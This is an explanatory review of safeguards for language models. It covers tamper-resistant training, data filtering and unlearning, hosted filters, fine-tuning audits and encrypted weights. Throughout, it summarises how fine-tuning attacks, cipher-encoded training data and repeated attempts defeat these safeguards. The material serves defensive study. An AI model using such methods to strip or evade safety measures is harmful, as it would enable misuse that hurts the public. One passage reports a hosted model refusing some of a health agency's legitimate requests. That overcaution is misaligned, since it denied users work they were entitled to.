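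The team then attacked the finished models in 26 ways for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects, usually for 500 steps. They scored them on multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent:

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous subject, no defence | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Best earlier method, after attacks | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
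| TAR, before attacks | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, after attacks (average) | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Other subjects, no defence | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Other subjects, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

On average, the attacks recovered little of what TAR had suppressed. But TAR lowered the model's scores on harmless subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer to accept when competitors release undefended models.

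TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After five attacks, the defended model gave harmful answers to 63.9 per cent of test requests, compared with 72.5 per cent for a model with ordinary refusal training. Its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

The defence also depended on which attacks the team simulated in training. One kind of attack raised an earlier version's score on dangerous biology to 58.7 per cent. When the team added a short form of that attack to the training, the score after such an attack fell to 29.7 per cent. The team took this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, though patching works only before release.

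### Turning harmful content into noise

RepNoise, the method in *Representation Noising* (Rosati et al., 2024), changes how a model represents harmful text instead of simulating an attacker. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. When the text is harmful, RepNoise tries to remove the useful information from those numbers, so that fine-tuning has little to work with.

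According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), RepNoise training has three goals: to make the model worse at predicting harmful text, to keep its performance on harmless tasks, and to push its internal representations of harmful text towards random noise. RepNoise is supposed to change the information the model can draw on, whereas ordinary refusal training mainly changes its responses.

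Its developers reported that a defended model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that more aggressive fine-tuning could break the defence, and found that its quality depended heavily on how many examples they used to build it.

### What happened when others ran the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the released versions of both defences. They mostly kept to the kinds of attack that the developers said they could withstand, and made only modest changes:

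| Change to the test | RepNoise | TAR for biology |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times | Worst run almost as harmful as with no defence, in two of three settings | Over 60% accuracy in the best run of all three attacks, close to the undefended model |
| Used standard training software | As vulnerable as with no defence | Attacks succeeded more consistently |
| Altered the training schedule slightly | Not tested | Attack recovered most of the knowledge every time |
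| Put the questions in the model's usual chat format | Not tested | An early version scored over 45% with no attack at all |
| Fine-tuned on harmless data | 100 examples largely restored harmful answers | Text the model was meant to retain largely restored the knowledge |

The last row is probably the most damaging, because training a model on something else should not bring back knowledge it has really lost. Both defences therefore seem to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

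Qi and colleagues suspected that TAR's protection came partly from instability in the attacker's training. The first few updates were so large that they damaged the model. Steadier training avoided this damage, and TAR then gave little protection.

They also found side effects that the original tests had missed. The updated TAR model's score on a broad multiple-choice test fell from 65.7 to 55.0 per cent, which might be tolerable. But on school mathematics problems, where it had to write out an answer, its score fell from 74.4 to 4.8 per cent, because much of what it wrote was nonsense. It often gave garbled replies even to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also answered other kinds of harmful request more often, and on one test its rate of harmful answers rose from 4.3 to 18.8 per cent.

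An average over many attacks can also hide the few that succeed. TAR's main result in the original paper was a mean over 28 attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves reported that one low-compute form of fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, largely broke the defence. Only two of the 28 attacks used it. Suppose that 26 attacks leave a model at 25 per cent and the other two bring it to 65 per cent. The average is about 28 per cent, which looks safe even though an attacker will use one of the two that work.

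Qi and colleagues say that a fair test starts by stating clearly what the defence should withstand. A safe's TL-15 rating, for example, means that it can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Evaluators should then design attacks for that defence, repeat them with different random choices, emphasise the worst result, and check a wide range of the model's ordinary skills.

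Tamirisa and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. They had already found that their harmless training text contained a lot of the material the model was supposed to lose, and had retrained the model on cleaner text. This fixed the problem with the chat format. They confirmed that the results after 1,000 steps varied with the order of the examples, and traced their earlier, better results to a software fault that had limited the test attacks to orders used in the model's training.

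The original paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps. The revision claims consistent resistance for only 500, which is still about eight times as long as the attacks in TAR's training. It also says that resistance to the cheap form of fine-tuning still varies. The TAR results above, apart from those of Qi's team, are from the revision.

### Longer attacks and newer defences

Later tests have mostly supported Qi's team. Casper and colleagues found in their review that fine-tuning can undo leading safety training within dozens of steps. Developers of specialised defences often report that these withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack them, the best defence lasts several hundred steps.

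Hossain and colleagues included TAR among the hardened models they compared. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76, on a scale from 0 to 1. But its accuracy on a difficult knowledge test was 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

The team also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Four left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models with safety training. Two others cut the Llama models' knowledge scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, but fine-tuning still produced harmful answers. The seventh, TAR, helped slightly on one model and not on the other two.

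The defences did better against weak attacks, which some of them were designed for. When the attack used at most 64 steps and 2 per cent harmful examples, a defence called Booster reduced one model's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither Booster nor TAR reduced any model's score below 0.82. Such a defence might therefore be useful to a supplier that limits how much customers can fine-tune a hosted model.

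Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined what happens when an attacker keeps training the model. They sorted fifteen defences into two groups. "Anchoring" defences, such as TAR and RepNoise, are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. "Self-destruction" defences let it learn but are meant to ruin its general ability as it does. Each defence assumes that the attacker is limited in some way, such as training for only a few steps, but nothing enforces that limit after release.

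They applied six of the defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model at three speeds, with three passes through the harmful examples. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same scale. A defended model could become somewhat more harmful and still be much safer than an undefended one, but with one of the Llama models at the highest speed, all six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

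One defence, however, kept harmfulness low on one model throughout. In several other runs, the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability, which is the aim of a self-destruction defence.

*TamperTest*, a framework for testing defences against tampering, measures the model throughout fine-tuning, not only before and after the attack, and combines the results into one number, the "tamper resistance integral". A defence that fails at once and one that holds for most of the attack can therefore get different scores, even if both models end up equally harmful.

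Testers still cannot try every attack. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that a few underlying factors explain much of how well models resist a variety of attacks, so a well-chosen sample might be fairly informative. The sample should also include attacks other than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources, without changing any weights.

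### The best defence so far

One way to defend against longer attacks is to simulate them during training. With TAR, this quickly requires too much computation, because TAR simulates a new attack for every update of the defended model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates a 300-step attack and reuses the result for 1,000 updates.

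If δ is the change that the attack made to the weights, PATCHER minimises

α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L is the model's error in predicting safe answers and α is 0.5. The first part trains the model to answer safely even after someone has shifted its weights by δ, and the second to answer safely as released. After 1,000 updates PATCHER simulates a new attack, and it goes through this cycle 15 times.

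The developers tested it on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using attacks of 2,000 steps in which a fifth of the examples were harmful. These are the shares of harmful answers afterwards on one set of requests, for attacks with three different collections of harmful examples:

| Defence | Collection similar to the training data | Second collection | Third collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
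| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

The results in the first column are impressive for such a long attack, and the faster version of PATCHER took only 55 per cent more time than ordinary safety training. The third column shows how much the benefit can shrink when an attacker uses different data. The protection also weakened as the number of examples grew. TAR did worse here than no special defence, although it had reduced harmfulness a little in the tests by Hossain's team. The ranking of defences therefore depends on the test.

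PATCHER probably has the strongest published results against long fine-tuning attacks on refusals. Earlier defences also looked good until others attacked them, so several hundred fine-tuning steps is still the safer estimate of how much this kind of training can withstand.

Fine-tuning attacks cost little money. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost of the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, at about $200, or 2 cents a step. At that rate, a 500-step attack would cost $10, and trying 40 variations of it, as Hossain's team did for each attack, would cost about $400. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They think it is unclear whether obtaining harmful examples would be a bigger obstacle.

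These estimates are for small models. If each step cost a hundred times as much on a very large model, 500 steps would cost $1,000, which a criminal group could still easily afford. The number of steps needed might also be higher or lower for larger models. The forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of this question, which matters because people worry most about misuse of the largest models.

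### Can anyone prove that a defence will hold?

No proof of tamper resistance could cover every attacker, because someone with enough data and computing power can train a new model, either from the released weights or from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude from their threat model anyone willing to spend a significant fraction of the original training cost. A useful proof would have to show that every attack below some budget fails, or at least every attack of a certain kind.

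The mathematics behind PATCHER doesn't do this. It concerns how accurately the defence estimates which way to change the weights. If the simulated attack has T₁ steps and the real one has T₂, with T₂ at least as large, the relative error σ in that estimate satisfies roughly

σ ≤ η [aT₂ + b(T₂ − T₁)]

where η is the size of each step, and a and b depend on how smoothly the model's errors change as its weights change. Simulating a longer attack makes the second term smaller, which is the argument for PATCHER's approach. But the first term keeps growing with the length of the real attack. The result also assumes that the attacker uses the same data as the simulation. Even a perfect estimate would only help the developer train a better defence, and would not guarantee that the defence holds.

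*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) establishes fundamental limits for methods that try to control how quickly fine-tuning succeeds. It suggests looking instead at cryptography or changes to the model's architecture. With some cryptographic methods, customers would no longer hold a model they can run freely.

### The customer who wants to fine-tune

Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model have a legitimate purpose, and being able to do so is one of the main reasons to choose such a model. A defence that blocked all fine-tuning would be easier to design, but it would block these legitimate users too.

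Tamper resistance interferes little with a customer's fine-tuning when the customer's subject is far from the restricted one. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biology-restricted model on economics texts. Its score on economics questions rose from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, while its score on dangerous biology rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 per cent. In attacks that included school mathematics, a model defended with PATCHER learned the mathematics about as well as an undefended one.

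TAR causes more trouble for customers whose work is close to the restricted subject. When it blocks an attack, it also leaves the model with poor general knowledge. Its developers consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem, but they warn that honest customers could damage their own model by training it on data that contains restricted material. A vaccine laboratory might make its model useless this way, much as strong vibration can lock an honest factory's machine tool.

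Fine-tuning on the same examples has the same effect whatever the user's purpose, so a defence that lets the laboratory teach the model advanced virology may let an attacker do so too. Qi's team found that fine-tuning even on text TAR was not meant to restrict could restore much of the restricted knowledge, so the laboratory might also remove the safeguard accidentally.

Developers could try to separate dangerous material from useful material more precisely, but in virology or computer security the two overlap so much that there may be no good way to do it. They could also give vetted laboratories a version without the safeguards, as American receiver makers did for NASA engineers, but a single leaked copy could supply everyone.

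## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model, 2025 to 2026

Tamper-resistant training starts with a model that has dangerous knowledge and tries to stop customers from reaching it. With data filtering, developers remove text on the dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns it. The model lacks the capability, much as the slowed AI chips lack the performance Nvidia took out.

Anyone who has a model's weights can teach it more, whereas nobody can add circuits to a finished chip. To undo filtering, a customer has to supply the missing knowledge, which is harder than bringing back suppressed knowledge by an amount that depends on the subject.

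### How one filter worked

In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute tried to keep models from learning about biological weapons. As a stand-in for that knowledge, they used facts about viruses and laboratory methods that experts consider related to such weapons but not dangerous in themselves.

A modern training collection contains hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. The team's filter therefore had a cheap stage and a careful one:

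1. A language model went through 24,453 documents on the subject and listed their key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A simple text search looked for those terms in every training document. About 92 per cent of documents did not contain enough of them to need a closer look.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to be about the unwanted subject. The filter discarded those above a set threshold.

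Because the classifier saw so few documents, it needed only about 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, it skipped the classifier and discarded everything the text search had flagged, which must have included a lot of ordinary biology. For another version, it used the classifier in the last part of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4 to 5 per cent.

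The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The standard test of the unwanted knowledge has four options per question, and the team found that always choosing the longest one scored 46 per cent, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that did not show the options together, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance.

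The team then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the excluded subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly weakened those added safeguards, just as harmless text had weakened TAR, but the filtered models still did not show the excluded knowledge, which is good evidence that they lacked it.

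### The price of the missing data

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is a lot compared with what earlier defences withstood, but it costs little. One estimate of about $200 may be too high. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put a single run at about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text.

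That condition may matter more than the computing. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the stand-in documents and their tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and suggests that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something similar. Truly dangerous material could be harder to find. But nobody knows how good the data has to be, and an attacker who wants one particular capability may need much less of it.

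Filtering provides little protection if the data is public. Maiwald's team tested this on protein models, which learn from sequences of protein building blocks as a language model learns from words. Biologists use these models to design medicines and to predict how mutations will change a protein. Developers usually release the weights, and the developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viruses or viral proteins out of the training data as a safeguard.

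Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, leaving viral proteins out of the training data for some of them. This filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences, which anyone can download. Fully restoring the lost ability cost less than 15 cents of computing for the smallest models, about $15 for one with 650 million weights, and $47 to $79 for the largest.

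The cost of restoring a filtered subject rose with model size. If it kept rising in proportion, it would reach about $80,000 for a model a thousand times larger than the largest one tested. That price would deter a hobbyist but not a government, though the figure is only a guess based on small models of a special kind.

### Reading what it never learned

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly from memory but well when given the relevant summary. A customer could get the same effect by connecting a model to a search tool.

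This is less of a concern for facts that are easy to look up, since the customer could find them without the model. A bigger worry is text that a novice could find but not understand, because a model with a good general knowledge of biology might explain it. The same ability also has a good use, because the supplier of a hosted model could filter its training data, then let only vetted customers, such as a vaccine laboratory, connect the model to a database of the missing material.

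The team found that circuit breaking could help. This safeguard trains a finished model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity, which makes it bad at using such text even when the text contains the answer. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection across the team's attacks, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and gave it the relevant text.

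The team also trained the models on false biology, on the theory that correct facts would be harder to teach to a model that had learned false ones than to one that had learned nothing about the subject. This didn't work, and the false documents often improved the models' scores on the unwanted subject, perhaps because they made the models more familiar with biology in general.

### Filtering compared with unlearning

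Unlearning is meant to delete knowledge from a trained model. It would be far more convenient than filtering, because a developer could decide after training what to remove, without retraining the model. One common method, RMU, trains the model to produce random internal signals when it processes text on the unwanted subject, much like the first step of TAR.

So far unlearning has mostly hidden knowledge rather than removed it, and *Deep Ignorance* reports that fine-tuning reverses unlearning about as quickly as it reverses tamper-resistant training. This is probably because training spreads knowledge of a subject across many of the weights the model uses for everything else, so a brief round of unlearning can stop the model from retrieving the knowledge in the usual way without erasing it.

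Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the two approaches directly. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and measured how much fine-tuning on medical text each model needed to catch up with one that had received ordinary training. For models with 1.8 billion weights:

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning needed to undo it, relative to unlearning |
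|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 |
| Filtering out whole documents | 1.5 |
| Letting the model read medical tokens but not learn to predict them | 3 |
| Replacing medical tokens with a placeholder | 13 |

Before the attack, the unlearned model predicted medical text worse than all the other models, so a developer who tested it only then would have thought it was the safest. Its predictions improved almost as soon as fine-tuning started.

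The second row also gives reason for caution about filtering. Removing whole documents was only slightly better than unlearning in that experiment, but more than ten times better than the alternatives in *Deep Ignorance*. The two results do not contradict each other, because the experiments differed in subject, model size and measure of success. Medicine is also harder to filter out because it appears in so many kinds of text.

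The argument for removing tokens instead of documents is that dangerous information can appear in otherwise harmless documents. An article about growing vegetables without soil may mention salmonella in one sentence, and a document filter has to either keep that sentence or remove the whole article. Keeping such sentences matters because models learn from them. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on English documents with occasional French phrases, and found that it had picked up some basic French.

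### Does filtering work better in larger models?

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering had more effect on the larger ones. They expressed the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = C / C₀

C is the computation used to train the filtered model, and C₀ is the amount an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown, C/C₀, was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. An unfiltered model could therefore match the one trained with token removal using less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of them described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

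In this experiment, models trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model. Some researchers had worried that a model would need knowledge of a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions on it, but these models apparently needed only to detect that the subject was unfamiliar.

A developer may want a model without dangerous knowledge for the public and one with it for trusted customers, but training a large model twice is very expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to get both from a single training run. Their method steers what the model learns about subjects such as virology and cybersecurity into separate modules, which the developer can remove before releasing the weights. The result closely matched data filtering in models with up to 5 billion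 weights, and resisted fine-tuning better than unlearning did. *DETER* (2026) tests a method that keeps the text filtering would discard and uses it during the original training to try to make the subject harder to learn later.

All of these models are small compared with the ones companies release. Two companies removed some material from much larger models, and both reported a smaller effect.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

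For gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, OpenAI applied the hazardous-material filters it had developed for GPT-4o to the training data and cut several biology collections roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues, who carried out the company's worst-case study, tested the effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After the team removed both models' refusals, the models did about equally well on biology tests.

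Halving the data is a much weaker step than removing nearly all of it, because a model may learn a fact just as well from fifty mentions as from a hundred. OpenAI therefore could not rely on the model lacking dangerous knowledge, and based its case for release on the copies it had trained to be dangerous.

The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. For biology, they trained gpt-oss on specialist questions, some about finding errors in laboratory procedures, and taught it to use a web browser better. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from security competitions. They then compared the resulting models with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

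The copy scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, where it scored one point higher. It was usually the best of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It did worse than human experts at correcting laboratory procedures.

The extra training did little to improve the copy's hacking ability, which stayed below o3's. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the copy's failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools or giving up too early on a good approach, not from a lack of security knowledge.

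Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology with open-weight models, but would not substantially advance it. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the copies, like o3, stayed below the "High" level.

The comparison with other open-weight models was cautious in one respect. It probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, because the team did not give the Chinese models the same training. But the attack was not quite the worst case, because the team did not train the model further on the documents that had been filtered out. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that doing so might have made it more dangerous. They also warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to earlier ones, because a series of small steps could still reach a dangerous level.

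### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. During development, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the released version's training and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

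Moonshot tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. To solve a task, a model had to take control of the flawed program within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
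| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But most of the improvement over K3 remained:

(81.0 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 83 per cent

So about five-sixths of the gain in hacking came without the security material that Moonshot had identified. Some of it may have come from material the company missed. According to Kimi's launch announcement, K3.1 Pro is also K3 with a great deal of further training. Moonshot apparently did not remove the security material from K3's original training, so K3.1 Pro probably still had whatever K3 had learned about hacking.

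AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The release may well have met that aim, since the company says stronger hosted models had been public for at least three months. But the removal did little to stop customers who wanted an open-weight model for hacking, because they could easily switch to DeepSeek's, which was free to download and did better on Moonshot's own test.

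In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the released model matched a hosted Anthropic model from June on three new simulated computer networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, had placed K3 significantly below the leading models.

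### Rare facts and general skill

In the medical experiments, filtering had more effect as models grew, but it did little in Moonshot's model, which was more than a thousand times larger. This is partly because Moonshot removed less material and removed it later. The tests also measured different things. Answering medical exam questions requires facts that a model must have read somewhere. Moonshot's hacking test supplied the program's source code and a short hint, so the model had most of the facts it needed, like the filtered biology models that were given the paper summaries. It still had to read code well and keep trying different approaches, and it could learn to do both from ordinary programming.

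OpenAI's results support the same conclusion. If a model fails at hacking because it manages its time badly, training that makes it better at helping with long tasks of any kind will also make it better at hacking.

Biology depends more on particular facts, though not entirely. Maiwald and colleagues found that leaving some families of viruses out of the training data mainly affected predictions for those families, which suggests that a model cannot easily work out one family from the others. But when the team fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would not have removed, the model recovered 63 per cent of its lost ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins. On a separate set of measurements, it recovered 33 per cent.

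*Deep Ignorance* also distinguishes knowledge from tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a developer can remove most of their sources. A tendency to insult people or go along with harmful requests needs no special knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost any text. Other researchers who filtered toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to talk into misbehaving. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

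Filtering is therefore most promising for dangers that depend on specialised facts that are hard to find elsewhere, such as how to make a particular virus spread more easily. It is much less promising for fraud, harassment and hacking. Moonshot would probably have had to remove a lot of ordinary programming as well to get its model's hacking score well below 81 per cent, and programming is one of the main things its customers want the model for.

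## Keeping the model or its key with the supplier

Moonshot released one set of weights to everybody, so it could not offer a skill to programmers without also giving it to hackers. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can decide whether to provide a skill for each customer and each request. As a middle option, a company can send out encrypted weights and keep the key.

### What a supplier can do from its own computers

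The main safeguard around a hosted model is usually a filter, which the customer cannot switch off. The filter is often a smaller AI model trained to tell harmful text from harmless text. It can check the customer's request before it reaches the main model, and the answer before it reaches the customer. If the filter detects something forbidden, the supplier's software withholds the answer.

Suppliers generally combine filters with other measures. Anthropic protects the commercial version of its model, Claude, in three ways, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It trains the model to follow human intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and requires users to agree to a policy on what they may do.

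Monitoring makes an imperfect filter much more useful. Suppose a filter misses 5 per cent of harmful requests, and each attempt has an independent chance of getting through. Someone who tries *n* times succeeds at least once with probability

P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 92 per cent after 50 attempts. If the supplier closes the account after five attempts, the figure is 23 per cent. Someone attacking an open-weight model can fail thousands of times at home without anybody noticing. However, a banned customer can open another account, so the supplier also needs to know who its customers are.

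Account checks let a supplier cut off some customers and loosen safeguards for others who have a good reason. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix this for the CDC alone.

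The supplier can also update a hosted safeguard after release. If someone finds a new way past a filter, the supplier can retrain the filter, and every customer gets the new version whether they want it or not.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, an opinion piece, argues that AI policy should focus on the places where people use models, through identity checks, monitoring and security controls, and that this will look more like fraud prevention than nuclear non-proliferation. That describes well what a supplier can do with a hosted model. The comparison with fraud prevention is weaker for open-weight models, because a hacker who is refused a hosted model can download an open-weight one that is only several months behind the best hosted ones.

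### Customers who train a hosted model

Hosted fine-tuning, as in the 2023 experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, is a middle case because the customer changes the model but the supplier keeps it. The supplier can check the customer's training examples, test the finished model, and filter what people do with it afterwards.

The supplier can start by screening the examples, but it may find nothing suspicious, because harmless examples can weaken refusals too, as the 2023 experiments found. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) cites that result as a reason not to rely on screening. It also considers customers who hide harmful material in a code that the model learns during fine-tuning.

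A supplier can test a fine-tuned model by comparing it with the original. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) uses an AI agent for this. The agent inspects the training examples, questions both models, and then rates the risk of the fine-tuning job. The study reports that such agents are useful for detecting harmful fine-tuning, though they may still miss many attacks.

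False alarms matter less with fine-tuning jobs than with ordinary requests, because there are far fewer of them. Suppose a supplier runs 10,000 jobs in a month, 20 of them malicious. An audit that caught 80 per cent of the malicious jobs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would flag 16 malicious jobs and about 100 honest ones. Staff could check all of these by hand. Four malicious jobs would still get through, so the supplier would also need filters on the finished model.

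Whoever runs those filters must choose which model checks the messages. The study of coded messages considers both a trusted model, which no customer has altered, and the fine-tuned model itself. The trusted model may be unable to decode messages in a code it wasn't trained on. The fine-tuned model can decode them, but the customer may have trained it on examples meant to make it a bad judge. Using both would probably be safer than using either alone.

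Suppliers still sell fine-tuning. The study of auditing agents lists services from Anthropic, Google and others that train a model to imitate the customer's example answers, and one from OpenAI that uses reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, the supplier can also check how answers are scored, because the model learns from the scoring as well as from the tasks.

Suppliers can also change the training process, for example by removing problematic examples, mixing in safety examples or using the opening-token protection that worked on Llama.

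### Encrypted weights on the customer's premises

Many customers don't want to send their data to a supplier, and many suppliers don't want to send their weights to a customer. Confidential computing is meant to satisfy both. It uses processors that can set aside an area of protected memory, which even the administrator of the computer cannot read. With this hardware, a model's weights can have a supplier lock:

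1. The supplier encrypts the weights and sends them to the customer, who cannot use them without the key.
2. The customer's computer loads the software that will run the model into protected memory.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of that software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software at all. It puts the fingerprint in a report and signs the report with a secret key of its own.
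4. A key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key into the protected memory.
5. The software decrypts the weights there and runs the model on the customer's data.

The third step, attestation, is the critical one. According to Nvidia, the signing key in its Blackwell chips is fused into the chip at the factory and never exposed to software. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a version in which each side must verify the other before the supplier's key is sent. It adds that the protection must cover GPUs as well as the main processor, because large models run on GPUs.

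Several companies now offer this. Nvidia publishes a reference design, with one version built on open-source software and another on Red Hat's. In March 2026 Fortanix (2026), a data security company, announced a product for running proprietary models on this kind of hardware. An engineer at ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, says on the Fortanix website that the system lets government, healthcare and finance organisations run its models on their own servers. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI as offering protected weights on customers' premises. In Nvidia's own tests, protected models ran at up to 98 per cent of their normal speed.

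The sellers present these products mainly as a way to protect trade secrets and private data, but the products could also keep a safeguard in place. If the approved software included a filter, a customer who removed it would change the software's fingerprint, and the key service would not release the key. The customer also couldn't fine-tune the weights unless the approved software allowed it.

However, the supplier gives up much of its ability to monitor use. In Nvidia's design, the supplier does not see the questions or answers, and according to Nvidia's documentation, the customer controls what operational data the system may log. A filter could still block a request, but the supplier would not know that the same customer had tried 50 times. The software could count the attempts and shut itself down, but that would be cruder than having a person investigate.

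| | Open-weight model | Encrypted weights on the customer's premises | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters the customer cannot remove | No | Yes, if the approved software includes them | Yes |
| Supplier can see misuse | No | Only if the customer shares records | Yes |
| Supplier can change safeguards or withdraw the model | No | When the machine next needs a key | At any time |
| Customer can fine-tune | Freely | Only with approved software | Only through the supplier |
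| Customer's data hidden from the supplier | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

The lock works only if everyone can trust the chip maker, because anyone with its signing keys could forge a report that an unprotected machine is secure. The supplier must also be able to stop issuing keys for the model, and the machine must need a new one periodically. Otherwise a customer with one key can run the model for years, just as the owner of a machine tool that needs a passcode only after being moved can keep using it in place.

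Security engineers probably worry most about the assumption that nobody will physically attack the hardware. Chip makers generally don't promise to withstand such attacks, which is reasonable in a guarded data centre but less so when the customer is the suspected attacker. Tee and Happel gave the same warning about the keys that would identify chips in location checks. One successful attack would be enough, because someone who extracted the weights from a single machine could post them online, and revoking keys would not undo the leak.

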